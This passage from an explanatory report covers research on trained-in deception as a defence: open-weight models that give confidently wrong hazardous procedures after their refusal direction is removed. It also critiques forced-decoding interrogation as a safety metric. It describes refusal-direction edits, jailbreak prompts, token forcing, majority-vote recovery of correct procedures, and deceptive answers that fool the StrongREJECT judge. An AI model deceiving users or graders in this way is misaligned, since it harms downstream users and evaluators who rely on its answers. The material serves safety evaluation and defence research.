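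A more targeted method trains the model to give false answers only after an attack. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that someone will remove the refusal direction from an open-weight model. His method simulates that edit during training and rewards the model for plausible answers that contain a critical error. Without the edit, the model learns to keep refusing harmful requests and to answer harmless ones as before. The defended Lisbon model would refuse until someone edited its weights, and would then say confidently that the capital is Porto.

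Russinovich, of Microsoft, first tested the principle with a harmless marker phrase in Qwen3-14B. After training under the simulated edit, the model wrote the marker in 0.55 percent of responses in its normal state and in 99.98 percent after a real edit. After ordinary training, it wrote the marker in 78 percent of responses in its normal state and in 0.14 percent after the edit.

He then applied the method to eight models and used GPT-4.1 to measure how often their answers about chemical and biological hazards had a fatal flaw, meaning that the procedure would fail as written. Seven models met his targets. The table shows three of them after the edit.

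| Model | Fatal flaws without the defence | Fatal flaws with the defence | Correct procedures pieced together from 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 63% |

The last column covers only 24 requests per model. It comes from a program that draws 64 answers, compares them element by element, and keeps the most common version of each element. If one answer names Porto, another Braga and another Faro, while the rest name Lisbon, the program keeps Lisbon. This worked well against Qwen3.5-27B, whose errors varied. Qwen3-14B tended to repeat the same error, so the program often kept it. In a larger test on that model, ten of the 15 procedures the program accepted as reliable contained a false critical element.

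The false answers also misled a standard judge. On one set of requests, the *StrongREJECT* judge gave the edited Qwen3-14B an average score of 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it. Yet 91 percent of the defended model's answers had a fatal flaw, compared with 32 percent of the undefended model's.

This defence hides knowledge without removing it. The models' scores on WMDP did not fall by more than chance would explain. When Russinovich used jailbreak prompts on the defended Qwen3-14B without editing its weights, the model refused only 1.7 percent of the time, and 19 percent of its answers had a fatal flaw, about the same as for the original model. Forcing tokens also leaves the weights alone, so it would probably get the model's usual answers too. A tester who compared forced answers with answers from a copy with edited weights could find the forced ones more accurate and wrongly conclude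 that forcing had improved them.

The deception could also hurt people who download a copy that someone else edited, without knowing that its answers are unreliable. In an audit, 6.9 percent of the defended models' outputs were potentially more dangerous because of their errors, compared with 1.3 percent of naturally flawed outputs. One model, gpt-oss-20b, also gave specific wrong values in ordinary laboratory protocols about five percentage points more often, even in its normal state. The defence works only for a first release, because anyone who already has the undefended version can use that instead.

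### Forced decoding as an internal test

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a developer could interrogate a model during safety training and use its resistance to measure progress. They reason that a model that resists forced tokens is less likely to be jailbroken by users who see only its text.

The idea has some merit, because if a model refuses every direct request, a developer can't tell from its refusal rate which refusals are fragile. Interrogation gives a number for each question, such as how many interventions it took to get an answer. A developer who ran the same search before and after a round of training could see which topics had improved.

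The average number of interventions is easy to misread, however, because it covers only questions on which the program succeeded. With Llama 2 70B, the average was 2.4 both when the program had 1,000 alternatives and succeeded on nearly every question, and when it had five and succeeded on only 4 questions. The average also depends on the method, since adding a forced opening cut it sharply for text-davinci-003.

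Whether models that resist interrogation also resist other jailbreaks is untested. The Purdue paper compares the methods on only one model, Llama 2 70B. The SEAM results are a reason not to assume they do, at least for open-weight models, because the 8B model resisted a forced opening far better than it resisted the edit to its weights.

The tested model also labels its own text to find the refusal points, so retraining it changes part of the test. A model that only became worse at labelling could then look more resistant. Using a fixed outside model for the labelling would avoid this, but the team got worse results when it used other models.

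A more serious problem is that resisting the attack is different from lacking the knowledge. A filtered model without refusal training might answer every question with fluent guesses. The Purdue criteria leave out accuracy, so many of those guesses could count as successful attacks, and the model would seem to have no resistance. A model with deeper refusal training could do very well on the same test with all its knowledge intact. A developer who ranked the two by score would then choose the model that knows more.

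Companies are better placed than outsiders to produce the comparison model, because they have the pretraining data and could train a small model on a filtered version of it. This would cost far more than running the interrogation program on a finished model, and results from small models might not hold for a flagship model.
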